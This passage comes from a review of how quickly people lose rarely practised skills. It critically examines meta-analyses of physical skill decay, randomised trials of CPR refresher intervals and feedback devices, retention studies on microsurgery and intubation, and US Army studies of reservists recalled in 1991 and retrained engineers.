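| Few steps | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 1.39 |
| Many steps | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| No known practice in the gap | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 1.17 |
| Occasional practice | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 1.04 |
| Told to be accurate | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 1.16 |
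| Told to be fast, or both | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 1.93 |

On real-world tasks, people lost accuracy at 0.05 a month, well below the pooled rate of 0.08. If they had also gained 1.49 in training, they would have lost half of that gain after 8.3 months, compared with 3.8 months for laboratory tasks. Because of rounding alone, the 8.3 months could be anywhere from about 7 to 10, and the true gain on real-world tasks may not be 1.49.

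The pooled line therefore probably overstates how much skill people lose on the job over a year. It predicts a loss of 1.18, while the line for real-world tasks predicts 0.93. But because the real-world line starts lower, both predict the same loss at three months, 0.48, so an employer considering quarterly practice can use either.

Tatel suggests that people retain real tasks better because they try harder at them. They may also get unrecorded practice. A medical student who learned to insert a breathing tube might do it, or watch it, on a hospital placement, whereas nobody comes across a laboratory tracking task outside a study. Tatel thinks it highly likely that some researchers did not report such opportunities. If so, part of the advantage would disappear for fallback skills, which people rarely get to use.

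Splitting the real-world tasks further, by occupation, gives results that are hard to believe. The monthly accuracy loss is 0.04 for medical and dental tasks and zero for military and transport tasks, and people appear to improve slightly at sports with time away. Pilots and gunners very likely lose more in a year than in a week. There were only 66 accuracy results for military and transport tasks, and Tatel concluded that the evidence did not show real differences between these occupations.

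#### Complexity

Tatel and his supervisor rated each task from one to three on its number of distinct steps, how much the steps had to be coordinated, and how much conditions changed while people worked. On all three scales, people tended to retain more complex tasks better, though for accuracy only the number of steps had a statistically significant effect. Wang had also found smaller losses for tasks with more steps, but larger losses for tasks that needed more coordination.

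This seems to contradict the Army's finding that soldiers forget tasks with many steps sooner. One possible explanation is that the complex tasks were more often real-world tasks, which averaged 1.78 for number of steps in Tatel's data, compared with 1.10 for laboratory tasks. He could not tell whether the extra steps or the real-world setting protected the skill. People also have more time to relearn during a long, complicated test. This result would be a poor reason to practise a long emergency procedure less often.

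The reviews also don't settle whether continuous control outlasts step-by-step procedures, as Farr believed it does. The 1998 review found the opposite, possibly because most of its continuous tasks were also cognitive. Wang agreed with Farr. Tatel found an advantage for continuous tasks in mixed scores but none in accuracy. He points out that many jobs combine both kinds of task. A surgeon, for example, alternates fixed steps with constant adjustment.

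#### Occasional practice

People who had a chance to practise during the gap lost accuracy at 0.02 a month, compared with 0.08 for everyone else. Tatel suggests from this that occasional tests may do a lot to maintain a skill. That is plausible, but his figures support it only weakly. The line for the practice group starts at a loss of 0.80, so at six months it shows a loss of 0.92, compared with 0.69 for the others. The practice group's loss does not become the smaller one until nearly ten months.

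The chance to practise is very unlikely to have caused the larger loss at the start. The studies that offered it probably differed in other ways. In some, medical students had optional access to a simulator. In others, the "practice" was an earlier retention test, so the result came from people taking their second test. Researchers can separate the effect of practice from such differences only by randomly assigning people to practise or not.

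#### Instructions

When researchers scored accuracy, the apparent loss grew twice as quickly if they had told people to work fast, or to be both fast and accurate, as it did if they had asked only for accuracy. Tatel doubts that instructions change how much skill people keep, and thinks people may balance speed and care differently after a long break. Employers who test staff every few months should therefore give the same instructions each time and tell people what the score will measure, because a change in pace could otherwise look like a change in skill.

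### How reliable the averages are

Time without practice explains only 14 percent of the variation between studies in accuracy loss, 5 percent in speed loss and 15 percent in mixed scores. The rest comes from differences in tasks, people, training and tests that the reviews mostly can't identify.

Tatel estimates that true losses in accuracy vary across studies around the line with a standard deviation of 0.65. At six months the line predicts a loss of 0.72. If the spread follows a bell curve, about two-thirds of studies have a true loss between 0.07 and 1.37, or between 5 and 92 percent of the average gain. An employer who knows only that someone last practised six months ago therefore can't tell whether they have lost almost none of their skill or nearly all of it.

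More studies would make the average more precise, but they would not narrow this range unless researchers also learned what causes it. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* acknowledges that there is still no definitive answer to how much of a skill people keep after disuse.

The average itself may also be too low. In 378 of the 1,352 results Tatel collected, people performed better after the gap than at the end of training. Most of those gaps lasted a week or less, when people may still have been learning, but 122 lasted longer. Tatel coded the first attempt after the gap whenever he could, but many researchers reported only an average over several attempts. Others measured speed and accuracy separately, and in 16 of the 122 cases one improved while the other got worse. Across the studies that reported both, changes in speed and accuracy had a correlation of only 0.16,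 so a speed test gives little idea of how much accuracy people have lost.

Dropout may also hide some skill loss. In one study, 13,176 people completed the training, but only 726 took the first retention test. If the people who return are more motivated or confident than those who don't, the group will appear to have kept more skill than it did.

The lack of experts in the studies, by contrast, tends to make the reviews overstate how much skill an experienced operator would lose. Tatel notes that most trainees finish a course before the skill becomes automatic. The reviews can't be used to estimate how much less an experienced operator would lose, even from the effect of overlearning, because 87 percent of the studies in the 1998 review did not report enough to measure it.

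#### Publication bias

Journals tend to prefer striking results, so a review of published studies can exaggerate an effect. Tatel therefore included theses, conference papers and technical reports. The average loss of accuracy was 0.53 in these and 0.35 in published studies. This is the reverse of the usual pattern, although the difference was not statistically significant. He suggests that many of the studies evaluated training courses, and that such evaluations are easier to publish if the trainees remember what they learned. If so, the published studies understate the loss.

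The result for the slope is more worrying. Accuracy loss grew faster with time in published studies than in unpublished ones, by 0.09 a month. That difference is as large as the pooled slope, so the unpublished studies alone would show little or no growth in loss over time. Tatel also checked whether small studies reported larger losses, as they would if small studies with unremarkable results had gone unpublished. For accuracy, one of his two tests suggested that they did and the other was inconclusive. He concluded that publication bias was unlikely to have changed his results substantially. That seems fair for the average loss, but the monthly rate is less certain than its narrow confidence interval suggests.

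### Using the averages to set a schedule

The averages are most useful for choosing between very different schedules, and can't distinguish between practicing every ten weeks and every fourteen. By the pooled line, people lose about a third of their accuracy gain in three months and four-fifths in a year. For speed, they lose about a sixth in three months and almost half in a year. Even at the slower rate for real-world tasks, they lose more than 60 percent of the average accuracy gain in a year. Someone who relies on annual practice to keep a new physical skill accurate therefore needs good evidence that their task is an exception.

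The half-loss time describes how fast a skill decays. It should not be used as the practice interval, because an operator who has lost half of what training taught them may already have been unsafe for months. The higher the minimum acceptable performance, the more often the skill must be practiced.

Employers also need to know how many people would fail, which an average doesn't show. Tatel excluded studies that reported only pass rates because he couldn't convert them into standardized differences. He does mention one study in which only 5 percent of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after certifying.

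The pooled line is useful as a first guess to check against a local test. An employer could score staff at the end of training and again three months later, without warm-up. The line predicts that accuracy will fall by about half a standard deviation. If it falls by a full standard deviation, the employer should shorten the interval between practice sessions, even if the average loss on other tasks is smaller. If it barely falls, the employer can try a longer interval with part of the group.

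There is no comparable trend line for purely cognitive skills, even as a starting point. The 1998 review found about one and a half times as much loss on cognitive tasks as on physical ones, but many of its tasks were artificial and the average loss did not rise steadily with time. Multiplying the monthly rate for physical skills by one and a half would therefore give a precise-looking but poorly supported estimate. Employers who want to know how quickly staff lose the ability to check code unaided will have to test that ability directly.

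## Randomized trials of refresher timing for emergency skills

The meta-analyses compare different tasks after different gaps, so they can't show how often people should practise. A trial can, if it teaches everyone the same skill and randomly assigns them to practise at different intervals, such as monthly or yearly. Researchers have run about a dozen trials of practice schedules for emergency skills, nearly all on cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR).

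CPR suits trials of refresher timing because most people who learn it seldom use it, but must start within seconds when they do. It also has a numerical standard, which most fallback skills lack. Guidelines recommend compressions 5 to 6 centimetres deep, at 100 to 120 a minute, with the chest fully re-expanding after each one. Sensors inside a training manikin record all of this, so researchers don't have to rely on an instructor's judgment.

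### Monthly, quarterly and yearly practice

The best-known comparison is *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues, 2019). It randomly assigned nurses at a hospital in Sudbury, Ontario, to practise every 1, 3, 6 or 12 months. In each session a nurse did two minutes of CPR on a manikin, with feedback from a screen and a coach, and repeated it up to three times until it was "excellent". Excellent CPR met each of three standards (correct depth, correct rate and full release) in at least 90 percent of compressions. All four groups took a test at the end of the year.

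| Practice interval | Nurses tested | Share with excellent CPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 26 | 58% |
| 3 months | 46 | 26% |
| 6 months | 47 | 21% |
| 12 months | 48 | 15% |

The monthly group did significantly better than each of the others, but it also had the highest dropout, which is why only 26 nurses appear in the first row. Without the extra dropout, it might have had 47. If none of the missing 21 could do excellent CPR, the monthly figure would be 15 out of 47, or 32 percent, which is hardly better than quarterly practice. That assumption is pessimistic, but nurses who give up on a monthly schedule may well be the ones who find CPR hardest. The differences among the other three groups are small enough to be due to chance.

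The trial measured learning as well as forgetting. According to NOSM (2019), a northern Ontario medical school with a faculty member on the research team, only 5 percent of the nurses performed excellent CPR at the start. Even the yearly group ended the trial better than it began. The monthly group had about a dozen coached sessions by then, so some of its advantage must come from the extra coaching.

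A second trial, with 87 staff who treat children, gave almost the same result. After a year, 54 percent of those who had practised monthly with feedback performed excellent CPR, compared with 15 percent of the control group. *Spaced Versus Massed Learning in Resuscitation Training (EIT #1601)* (Yeung, Djarv and colleagues, 2020), an evidence review for the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR), describes the trial.

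Monthly practice therefore helps, but in both trials more than 40 percent of the people who did it still missed the standard. How much this matters depends on whether "excellent" is the right minimum standard, and a different minimum gives a very different practice interval. *The Effect of “Online–Simulation–Bedside” Three-Step Teaching Method in Team Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills* cites a study of 205 medical students whose average retention was 90 percent after one month, 74 percent after 18 months and 61 percent after 42 months. Based on such figures, some researchers have suggested that retraining every 18 to 24 months is enough to keep 70 percent of the skill. The gap between the one-month and 18-month intervals is probably mostly due to how performance was measured. The Sudbury test counted people who hit three strict targets at once, while the other study averaged scores, and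 an average can be high even when many individuals fall short.

The interval also depends on which part of the job matters most. In another trial in the review by Yeung and colleagues, nurses received either 15-minute drills on their own wards, at one of three frequencies, or only the standard course. The trial measured how soon they began compressions and how soon they delivered an electric shock.

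| Drill interval | Median time to first compression | Median time to shock |
|---|---|---|
| Standard course only | 33 seconds | 157 seconds |
| 6 months | 21 seconds | 138 seconds |
| 3 months | 14 seconds | 115 seconds |
| 2 months | 13 seconds | 109 seconds |

Practising every three months produced nearly all of the improvement, so a hospital whose main problem is slow starts could reasonably choose quarterly drills. One that needs precise compressions would have to practise more often.

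For people who otherwise get no practice, one refresher makes a large difference. In a trial with members of the public, everyone took a 45-minute course and half had a 15-minute refresher six months later. In a two-minute test at one year, the refreshed group averaged 69 correct chest compressions and the others averaged 36. But the refreshed group averaged 182 compressions overall, so only about four in ten were correct.

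Trials comparing refreshers at three months with refreshers at six months have had conflicting results. Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills according to training*, found no difference and concluded that six months may be sufficient. A large American study of nursing students found a difference.

### The same number of sessions, spaced differently

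*Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues, 2020) reports the first part of that study, which recruited 475 nursing students at ten schools and gave all of them four sessions, spaced a day, a week, a month or three months apart. Every session opened with a test without feedback, in which the student did 60 compressions and gave 12 breaths with a bag and mask. The manikin's software scored compressions and breaths separately out of 100, with 75 as the pass mark. The table gives the average scores on these tests for the first and fourth sessions.

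| Gap between sessions | Compressions, first | Compressions, fourth | Breaths, first | Breaths, fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 62 | 90 | 18 | 88 |
| 1 week | 55 | 88 | 16 | 85 |
| 1 month | 55 | 83 | 18 | 78 |
| 3 months | 60 | 81 | 23 | 68 |

All of these students were certified in basic life support when they enrolled, but their average scores on the first test were below passing for both parts, and far below for breaths.

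The comparison in the table unfairly favors the daily group, which had the best results. That group took its fourth test one day after its third session, while the quarterly group had gone three months without practice. Researchers have to test everyone after the same delay to find out which spacing preserves more skill.

The second phase came closer to doing so. In *Personalized Training Schedules for Retention and Sustainment of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills*, Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2022) retested 336 of the students, most of them three or six months later. Among those who had trained at intervals of a day or a week, compression performance fell by 0.44 standard deviations at three months and 0.38 at six. Those who had trained at intervals of a month or a quarter showed no significant decline. By then the groups scored about the same, with no statistically significant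 difference, although the paper's abstract says the widely spaced students performed better.

Wide spacing slowed the loss of skill, as the spacing effect predicts, but students started from a lower peak and had no clear advantage in the end. Four quarterly sessions also take nine months, compared with four days for daily ones, and the student may have to treat somebody in that time. Oermann and colleagues recommend spacing the first sessions by days and later refreshers by months. This seems right for a fallback skill that people may need soon after training.

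Spacing out training sessions may matter more for the harder parts of a procedure. In a trial described by Yeung and colleagues, ambulance staff took a course in children's resuscitation either as four weekly sessions or on two consecutive days. Three months later, both groups performed chest compressions equally well, but the weekly group was better at ventilating an infant with a bag and mask and at putting a needle into bone to deliver drugs.

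### Refreshers timed to each person

A fixed refresher interval can be too long for some people and too short for others. If a quarter of a group falls below the minimum standard within a month, refreshers every three months leave those people below it for two months out of three and waste the time of colleagues who could have waited a year. Oermann and colleagues tested an alternative to fixed intervals in the last phase of their study. For a year, the students refreshed their skills every three months, every six months, or on dates chosen by the Predictive Performance Optimizer, software built on the Predictive Performance Equation.

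After each session, the software refitted the equation to all of that student's compression scores. If the scores had not yet settled above 75, it booked the next session for a week later. If they had, it predicted the day the student's score would fall to 75 and booked the session for that day, at most six months ahead. No student had to do more than ten sessions.

At the end of the year, the students with personal schedules scored about as well on compressions as those who had practised quarterly, and both groups beat the six-monthly group by about a third of a standard deviation. The average score was above 75 in all three groups, so an employer looking only at averages would have seen no problem with six-monthly practice. Scores varied significantly less among students with personal schedules than in the other two groups, and fewer of them scored below the pass mark.

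They achieved this with an average of 3.28 sessions, 18 percent fewer than the quarterly group's four. About half the students needed two sessions, a third needed three or four, and 14 percent needed five or more, including a few who used all ten. Such large differences among students on the same courses help explain why averages from other studies are a poor guide to any one person.

Part of the even performance may reflect recent practice more than lasting skill. Students who kept failing came back every week, so some of the weakest may have practised only days before the final test, while strong students had gone six months without practice. Only 225 of the 475 students finished, mostly because the others graduated and moved away. The manikin's manufacturer funded the study, and three of its five authors are named as inventors on the software's patents. Because of the six-month limit,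 the study also could not show how long the best students could have waited, since the software often predicted that they would still be above 75 by then.

The software also did not account for breaths, which faded faster than compressions. Among students whose initial training sessions were days apart, breathing scores fell by 0.67 standard deviations over the year with refreshers every six months, but quarterly refreshers prevented this decline. If a schedule is based on compressions alone, someone could be judged competent but no longer be able to ventilate a patient, so the refresher interval should depend on the essential part of the skill that fades fastest.

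A simpler way to personalise practice is to tailor retraining to measured competence. Gugelmin-Almeida, Jones and colleagues (2022) did this with 118 healthcare students in *A novel retraining strategy of chest compression skills for infant CPR* and reported high retention. The study was observational, so it can't show that the tailoring was responsible.

### Feedback devices

Better initial training might let people practise less often. In *Impact of a Real-Time Feedback Device on the Quality of Chest Compressions* (D'Argent, Vandenabeele and colleagues, 2026), employees of two Belgian companies learned CPR in a two-hour course. Some groups trained with a card-sized device on the manikin's chest that gave real-time feedback on their compressions, and others trained without it. The researchers tested everyone immediately after the course and again four months later, with no practice in between.

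The share of compressions at the right rate fell from 66.9 to 35.5 percent without the feedback device (a relative drop of 46.9 percent) and from 72.9 to 53.7 percent with it (a relative drop of 26.3 percent). The device made no significant difference to depth. Even at the first test, people in the feedback group got the depth right only 55 percent of the time, perhaps because they lacked the strength or were afraid of hurting someone.

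This result doesn't show that feedback in training protects a skill, because the feedback group also had the device switched on during both tests. The trial measured how well people perform with an aid, and their performance still declined. Finding out whether they had retained more skill would have required testing them without the device. Anyone who tests staff on a fallback skill also has to decide whether to allow the aid, and if people need the skill when the equipment fails, the test should be unaided.

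The drop of 46.9 percent also makes the change in performance look larger than it was. Without the device, the average rate fell 13 percent, from 108 to 94 compressions a minute. This put a large share of compressions outside the acceptable range, which starts at 100. Only 101 people contributed results, against a planned 174, and about half of those eligible were missing from the analysis.

### Confidence and measured skill

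The trials give little reason to rely on people to notice when a skill has slipped and book their own refreshers. Oermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which nursing students who practised for six minutes a month gained confidence as well as skill. In a trial on resuscitating newborns, included in the review by Yeung and colleagues, students who had refreshers also reported more confidence after six months, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both findings compare group averages, so they don't show whether the more confident people within a group perform better, which a manager needs to know when deciding whom to retrain.

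People seem more confident in skills they have practiced more. Gent and Kainth (2022), in *Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed procedures*, describe a survey of European cardiology trainees, who felt least comfortable with pericardiocentesis (draining fluid from around the heart through a needle) and had also had the least simulator training in it. This suggests that people have some idea of what they never learned properly, but it is much weaker evidence that they notice when they are gradually losing a skill they once performed well. Gent and Kainth also warn that very realistic simulators may make novices overconfident.

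Written tests aren't a safe substitute either, and the only dependable way to find out whether people can still do a procedure is to have them do it. In one study of 100 nursing students covered by Yeung and colleagues, those who practised monthly scored 11.5 out of 14 on theory after six months, against 9.5 for those who did not practise, yet their CPR was no better. In a newborn resuscitation trial, a booster nine months after the course improved hands-on performance at 15 months from 64 to 72 points out of 107, but left knowledge scores unchanged.

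### Other rare procedures

Stitching under magnification is a finer skill than CPR, which is short and physical and has a simple rhythm. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026) retested 25 of 30 medical students who had gone a year without practice after an eight-hour course. The students had to close a slit in a silicone tube 6 millimetres wide with 12 stitches.

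| Measure (median) | End of course | One year later | Share of training gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 28.5 minutes | 34.1 minutes | 76% |
| Errors | 42 | 56 | 68% |
| Quality rating, 4 to 12 | 9 | 7 | 60% |

These students kept more than the meta-analysis of physical skills would predict, since its trend lines imply losing almost half of a gain in speed and about four-fifths of a gain in accuracy within a year. With 25 people, the estimates are rough, and the share of error reduction they kept could be anywhere from 25 to 92 percent. The students warmed up with six stitches before the test at the end of the course but had no warm-up a year later, which makes the loss look larger. But they could rewatch the teaching videos before the later test, which makes the loss look smaller.

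When the students repeated the task after a five-minute break, their speed was back at its old level, but their quality rating was not, and they still made a median of five more errors than at the end of the course. People who look fluent again may therefore still be error-prone. Students who had learned from a tutor lost less speed over the year than those who had learned from videos, but this comparison was exploratory, and all five dropouts came from the video group.

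Schildt and colleagues suggest that a warm-up before an operation could make up for much of the decay. This is useful advice for a surgeon returning from leave, but not for a miner who has to put on breathing apparatus in smoke or a passenger strapped into a helicopter that has overturned under water.

Clinicians may also have to pass a breathing tube into a newborn's windpipe without a chance to rehearse. A trial reviewed by Yeung and colleagues compared standard teaching with extra practice, either weekly or on consecutive days, for students on a children's ward placement. The number who succeeded at the first attempt rose from 3 to 11 with standard teaching, from 6 to 26 with weekly practice, and from 4 to 29 with practice on consecutive days. The two practice schedules worked about equally well, as in the later stages of the nursing student study. The trial covered only the placement,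 so it can't show how long the benefit of either schedule lasts.

Gent and Kainth found that studies disagree about how long people retain skills for rare procedures. Some report that people kept a skill for 14 months after simulator training, and others report worse performance after six months. The studies were small and differed in design, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the procedures.

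### Current recommendations

The resuscitation bodies agree that people should spread out their practice, but none gives a single interval for professionals. The American Heart Association's *Part 12* (2025), a guideline on teaching resuscitation, gives its strongest class of recommendation to booster sessions after a course taught in one block, and calls replacing the block with spaced sessions "reasonable." It cites trials of boosters at intervals of one to six months and lists the best frequency for particular groups as a question for research.

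European advice is similar. The UK version, *Education Guidelines* (Lockey, Yeung and colleagues, 2025), advises instructors to use spaced learning, but the only frequency it gives is annual training in schools. A draft of the European document, *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025* (Nabecker, de Raad and colleagues, 2025), describes spaced learning as several short sessions spread over time but doesn't specify the gap between them.

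The evidence behind this advice is older than its publication dates suggest. *2025 International Consensus on Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation and Emergency Cardiovascular Care Science* (Greif, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists spaced learning among the topics that ILCOR did not review for 2025. ILCOR's last full review, by Yeung and colleagues, covered 17 studies, 13 of them randomised. It rated the certainty of the evidence as very low and made only a weak recommendation. A brief update followed in 2022.

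The American Heart Association reached a firmer recommendation from largely the same trials because it judges educational research differently. The usual grading system lowers a study's rating if participants know which group they are in, if the sample is small, or if the outcome is something other than patients' health. The association argues that this is unfair to teaching studies, since nobody can practise CPR without knowing it. That is reasonable, and a strong recommendation is easy to defend when a useful refresher takes a few minutes and does no harm. But the argument applies only to whether refreshers help. The trials are still too few and too small to show whether a nurse should have one every month or every three months.

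A newer review, Lee's (2026) *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, doesn't change this. It examined 20 studies published up to June 2024 and concluded that spaced training generally improves retention. Only two of the 20 were randomised comparisons of practice schedules, and both studied the same 475 nursing students. The first compared four spacings and was not designed to measure retention, but Lee describes it as a comparison of spaced with massed training that found better retention at three months. Lee also omits the Sudbury trial, the most direct test of the review's subject.

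### From manikins to patients

Yeung and colleagues found no study that compared practice schedules by how well people performed in real resuscitations or by how many of their patients survived in good condition. The closest was an observational study in which birth attendants practised on a manikin for three to five minutes a week. Deaths of newborns within 24 hours fell from 11.1 to 7.2 per thousand. The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospital could account for the fall.

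Ambulance records offer indirect evidence that recent practice matters. The American Heart Association describes a study in which patients were less likely to survive to leave hospital if the team treating them had not handled a cardiac arrest in the previous six months than if it had handled one in the past month. Years of experience made no detectable difference. Busy teams may differ from quiet ones in other ways, such as how quickly they can reach a patient, and other studies of exposure to cardiac arrests gave inconsistent results. Still, the study's findings are what one would expect if the skill fades between uses and long service does little to protect it.

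Few of the trials lasted longer than a year, which is enough time for four quarterly refreshers but only one yearly one, so they can't show whether someone who has practised monthly for five years still needs to practise that often. The theory behind personal schedules predicts that the intervals could lengthen by then. A hospital could check this cheaply by moving some of its most reliable staff to longer gaps between refreshers and testing their skills.

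The refresher trials varied the number of sessions as well as the interval between them, so either could explain the benefit. In Sudbury the monthly group practised about twelve times as often as the yearly group, and the nursing students on quarterly refreshers had four sessions while those on six-monthly refreshers had two. An employer could improve readiness by rescheduling the sessions it already pays for if timing produces the benefit, but would have to pay for more sessions if the amount of practice does. A trial could separate the two effects by giving every group four refreshers, at one-month or three-month intervals, and testing everyone six months after their last session.

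## Military field studies and reservist call-ups

Armed forces have to keep people ready for a long list of tasks, many of which they seldom perform, whereas CPR is a single short skill that nurses can rehearse on their own wards. In *The Doing*, a review for MITRE, Gawron (2019) notes that soldiers must stay prepared for some tasks that may never come up outside training in anyone's career. Practice requires instructors, vehicles and ammunition, so commanders need to know which tasks to refresh and when. According to an early report by the U.S. Army Research Institute, soldiers who get a refresher too early spend time on tasks they still remember, while those who get it much too late need complete retraining because a brief refresher no longer works.

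The problem is worst for the Individual Ready Reserve, Americans who have left the forces but still owe years of service. They belong to no unit and most receive no training, but the government can still call them back. Task & Purpose (2026), a military news site, reports that the Army and Marine Corps recalled about 18,000 people between March 2003 and August 2006.

### Experiments on mechanics, infantrymen and gunners

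In the early 1980s, Rose, Czarnolewski and colleagues ran a three-year series of field experiments for the Army Research Institute, reported in *Acquisition and Retention of Soldiering Skills* (1985). Soldiers repeated each task, with corrections, until they got it right once, or three times for half the tasks. They then went back to normal duty and took the same tests some months later.

The first group were mechanics who repaired tracked vehicles. After two months they averaged less than one error per task, but they were slower on every task. They had technical manuals and no time limit, so they could look up what they had forgotten. When they retrained, nearly all met the standard again within two attempts.

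The researchers tested the second group, 165 infantrymen, on 18 tasks that soldiers do without a manual. After two months, performance had fallen on all of them, most sharply on the mental tasks. None could name the military vehicles they had learned to recognise, and very few could tell friendly vehicles from hostile ones. They still did well on some of the physical tasks. Over the next two months, they got worse at most of the mental tasks and stayed about the same on most of the physical ones. At six months, scores rose on almost every task. The researchers attributed this to the way the unit had run the test and left those results out of their analysis.

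The third group consisted of 145 howitzer crewmen. They took their first test before any retraining, four to twelve months after finishing initial training, so that test is informative on its own. The table shows five tasks from that training.

| Task | Soldiers who made no error | Average share of steps correct | Soldiers who had not done the task for six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble a machine gun | 93% | 95% | 91% |
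| Set up and recover aiming posts | 77% | 96% | 13% |
| Select ammunition | 35% | 83% | 19% |
| Sight a target through the telescope | 21% | 32% | 32% |
| Align the telescope with the gun | 10% | 12% | 39% |

Nine in ten of the crewmen had not handled the machine gun for six months, yet almost all of them could assemble it. Far more had recently practiced aligning the telescope, but hardly any could do it. The time since last practice would therefore have been a very poor guide, on its own, to which task needed a refresher.

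Some of the crewmen may never have learned to align the telescope properly. The training school had tested them on the machine gun and the aiming posts at the end of the course, but it had taught telescope alignment without testing it. The Army did not have their scores from the end of the course, so there is no way to separate poor learning from decay.

The extra correct repetitions made no consistent difference to what the mechanics or the gunners remembered. This is weaker evidence against overlearning than it sounds, because two more repetitions on the same day is little extra practice. The soldiers' aptitude scores did not consistently predict retention either.

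### The 1991 call-up

In January 1991, during the Gulf War, the US Army involuntarily recalled part of the Individual Ready Reserve for the first time. Those recalled were about half of the members who had left active service or a reserve unit within the previous 12 months. More than 17,000 reported, including 3,869 infantrymen.

The call-up was a natural experiment because the soldiers had not chosen when to return. They had been away for between a few weeks and about a year, so researchers could compare those who had left recently with those who had left earlier, much as if the researchers had assigned the gaps themselves.

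An Army Research Institute team led by Robert Wisher gathered test scores for 6,390 of the recalled soldiers. *The Mobilization of Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Infantrymen During Operation DESERT STORM* (Evans, 1992) summarises the results. Job knowledge decayed mostly within six months, while weapons qualification skills decayed mostly after ten months. Soldiers who had scored well on the Army's skill tests before leaving retained the most. Tank crews and combat engineers lost more than infantrymen, mechanics and supply staff.

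The common summary, six months for procedural skills and ten months for motor skills, is broader than what the team measured. The six-month figure comes from written tests, which show whether a soldier knows the answer, not whether he can carry out the procedure. The ten-month figure comes from shooting and similar weapons tests, and it depends on the minority of recalled soldiers who had been away longest, because most had been away for less than ten months.

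Evans checked the ten-month figure in one infantry company of 241 men. Those who had been in the reserve for less than ten months hit an average of 26.9 of 40 rifle targets, and those who had been in it longer hit 25.7, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But time in the reserve is a rough measure of time without practice, because a soldier may have last fired a rifle long before he left the Army. The result was clearer when Evans grouped the men by when they had last qualified with a rifle.

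| Last rifle qualification | Soldiers | Average hits out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Within the past year | 142 | 27.1 |
| 1 to 2 years ago | 37 | 26.2 |
| More than 2 years ago | 25 | 22.2 |

The pass mark was 23. In this company the drop came after two years, not ten months. However, the last group had only 25 men, and they may have been poorer shots to begin with. Men who had come from part-time units, or had never served in a unit, also averaged about 22.

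#### What the infantry tests missed

The infantry reports concluded that the reservists had kept their basic skills well. *The Mobilization of Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Infantrymen During Operation Desert Storm* (Terry, Evans and colleagues, 1992) surveyed 2,641 reservists who had served for about three years and then been away for six months on average. On eleven gunnery drills for the Bradley fighting vehicle, 92 to 100 percent passed at the first attempt. With a light machine gun, the reservists averaged 26 hits, compared with 22 for new recruits.

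Almost none of these were cold tests, though. The company that Evans followed took its rifle test on the sixth day of a ten-day refresher. The men had handled rifles on the first day, and they spent the morning before the test adjusting their sights on a firing range. Three-quarters passed at the first attempt, and all but four of the 204 men with recorded scores had passed after up to three more attempts. This is good evidence that trained infantrymen are fit to shoot again within a week, but little evidence of how well they would have shot on the day they arrived.

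The tests also concentrated on weapons, but when Terry and colleagues asked over a thousand of the soldiers, before most of the training began, what they needed more training in, only 22 percent named weapons. Forty-six percent named cross-country navigation, 41 percent fighting in towns, and 35 percent communications. Navigation and communications depend much more on recall and judgment than weapons skills do, and the earlier infantry experiment found that people lose such skills quickly. A recalled company could therefore pass nearly every test on the range and still be unready. Only 21 percent of the men said they could go into combat without more training.

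Evans also reports that, in Wisher's data, soldiers' ratings of their own skill were a good guide to their performance. This is more encouraging than the results from CPR training, but most of the soldiers filled in the questionnaire just before they left the mobilization station, after they had been through the refresher and seen how they did. Asking them on arrival would be a better test of self-knowledge.

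### How quickly retraining worked

The best account of relearning comes from a practice call-up in Missouri two years later. In *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve*, Wisher, Kern and colleagues (1994) studied 76 engineers who had volunteered for it. Others have sometimes confused this group with the soldiers recalled for the war. Some of the volunteers had been out of the Army for more than ten years. Half had served at least one full tour of duty, and the other half had been on active duty only for their initial training.

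The engineers had five days of retraining, with 27 hours scheduled for the tasks of their trade, including five on explosives and seven on mines. Before each task, the instructors invited anyone who thought he could still do it to take the test straight away. Very few came forward, and most of those failed. Everyone else watched a demonstration, practised briefly and took the test. After that, the men who had served full tours did 85 percent of the tasks without an error or a prompt, and those with only initial training did 81 percent. With prompting, both groups completed nearly all the rest.

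After a few hours of instruction, most of the engineers who had been unable to pass could do so. But they were tested immediately after the lesson. Wisher and colleagues warn that a soldier may simply copy what the instructor has just done and forget it within minutes, and they did not retest anyone later.

The results were less favorable on the engineers' written test, where the average score on the retrained tasks rose from 62 to 74 percent and the share who reached the 70 percent standard rose from 38 to 63 percent. The gains were very uneven. The table divides the 70 men with complete records by length of service and by whether they scored above or below the national midpoint on the Army's entrance test.

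| Group | Reached the standard before retraining | Reached it after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Full tour, higher aptitude | 78% | 100% |
| Full tour, lower aptitude | 44% | 50% |
| Initial training only, higher aptitude | 25% | 83% |
| Initial training only, lower aptitude | 9% | 36% |

Men with higher aptitude scores who had never served a full tour started far behind but almost caught up in five days. Men with lower scores gained much less, even if they had years of experience. A short refresher given to everyone is therefore likely to be too short for some people. Scores on tasks the course left out did not change, so practising one part of the job did not improve the others.

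#### Did time away matter?

Wisher and colleagues concluded that time since leaving the Army had no systematic effect on what the engineers knew when they arrived or how much they regained. They recommended that the Army first recall people who had completed a full tour, then consider aptitude, and only then how long they had been away.

Their data do not support this conclusion so firmly. It comes from splitting each half of the sample into six small groups, which makes a real effect hard to detect. Among the men with initial training only, those with higher aptitude did 98 percent of the tasks without error if they had been out for two years or less, and 87 percent if they had been out for more than four. For those with lower aptitude, the figures were 81 and 68 percent. The differences were not statistically significant, but the comparison included only 31 men. In a separate regression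 that used exact months instead of three broad bands, time away did significantly predict scores after retraining.

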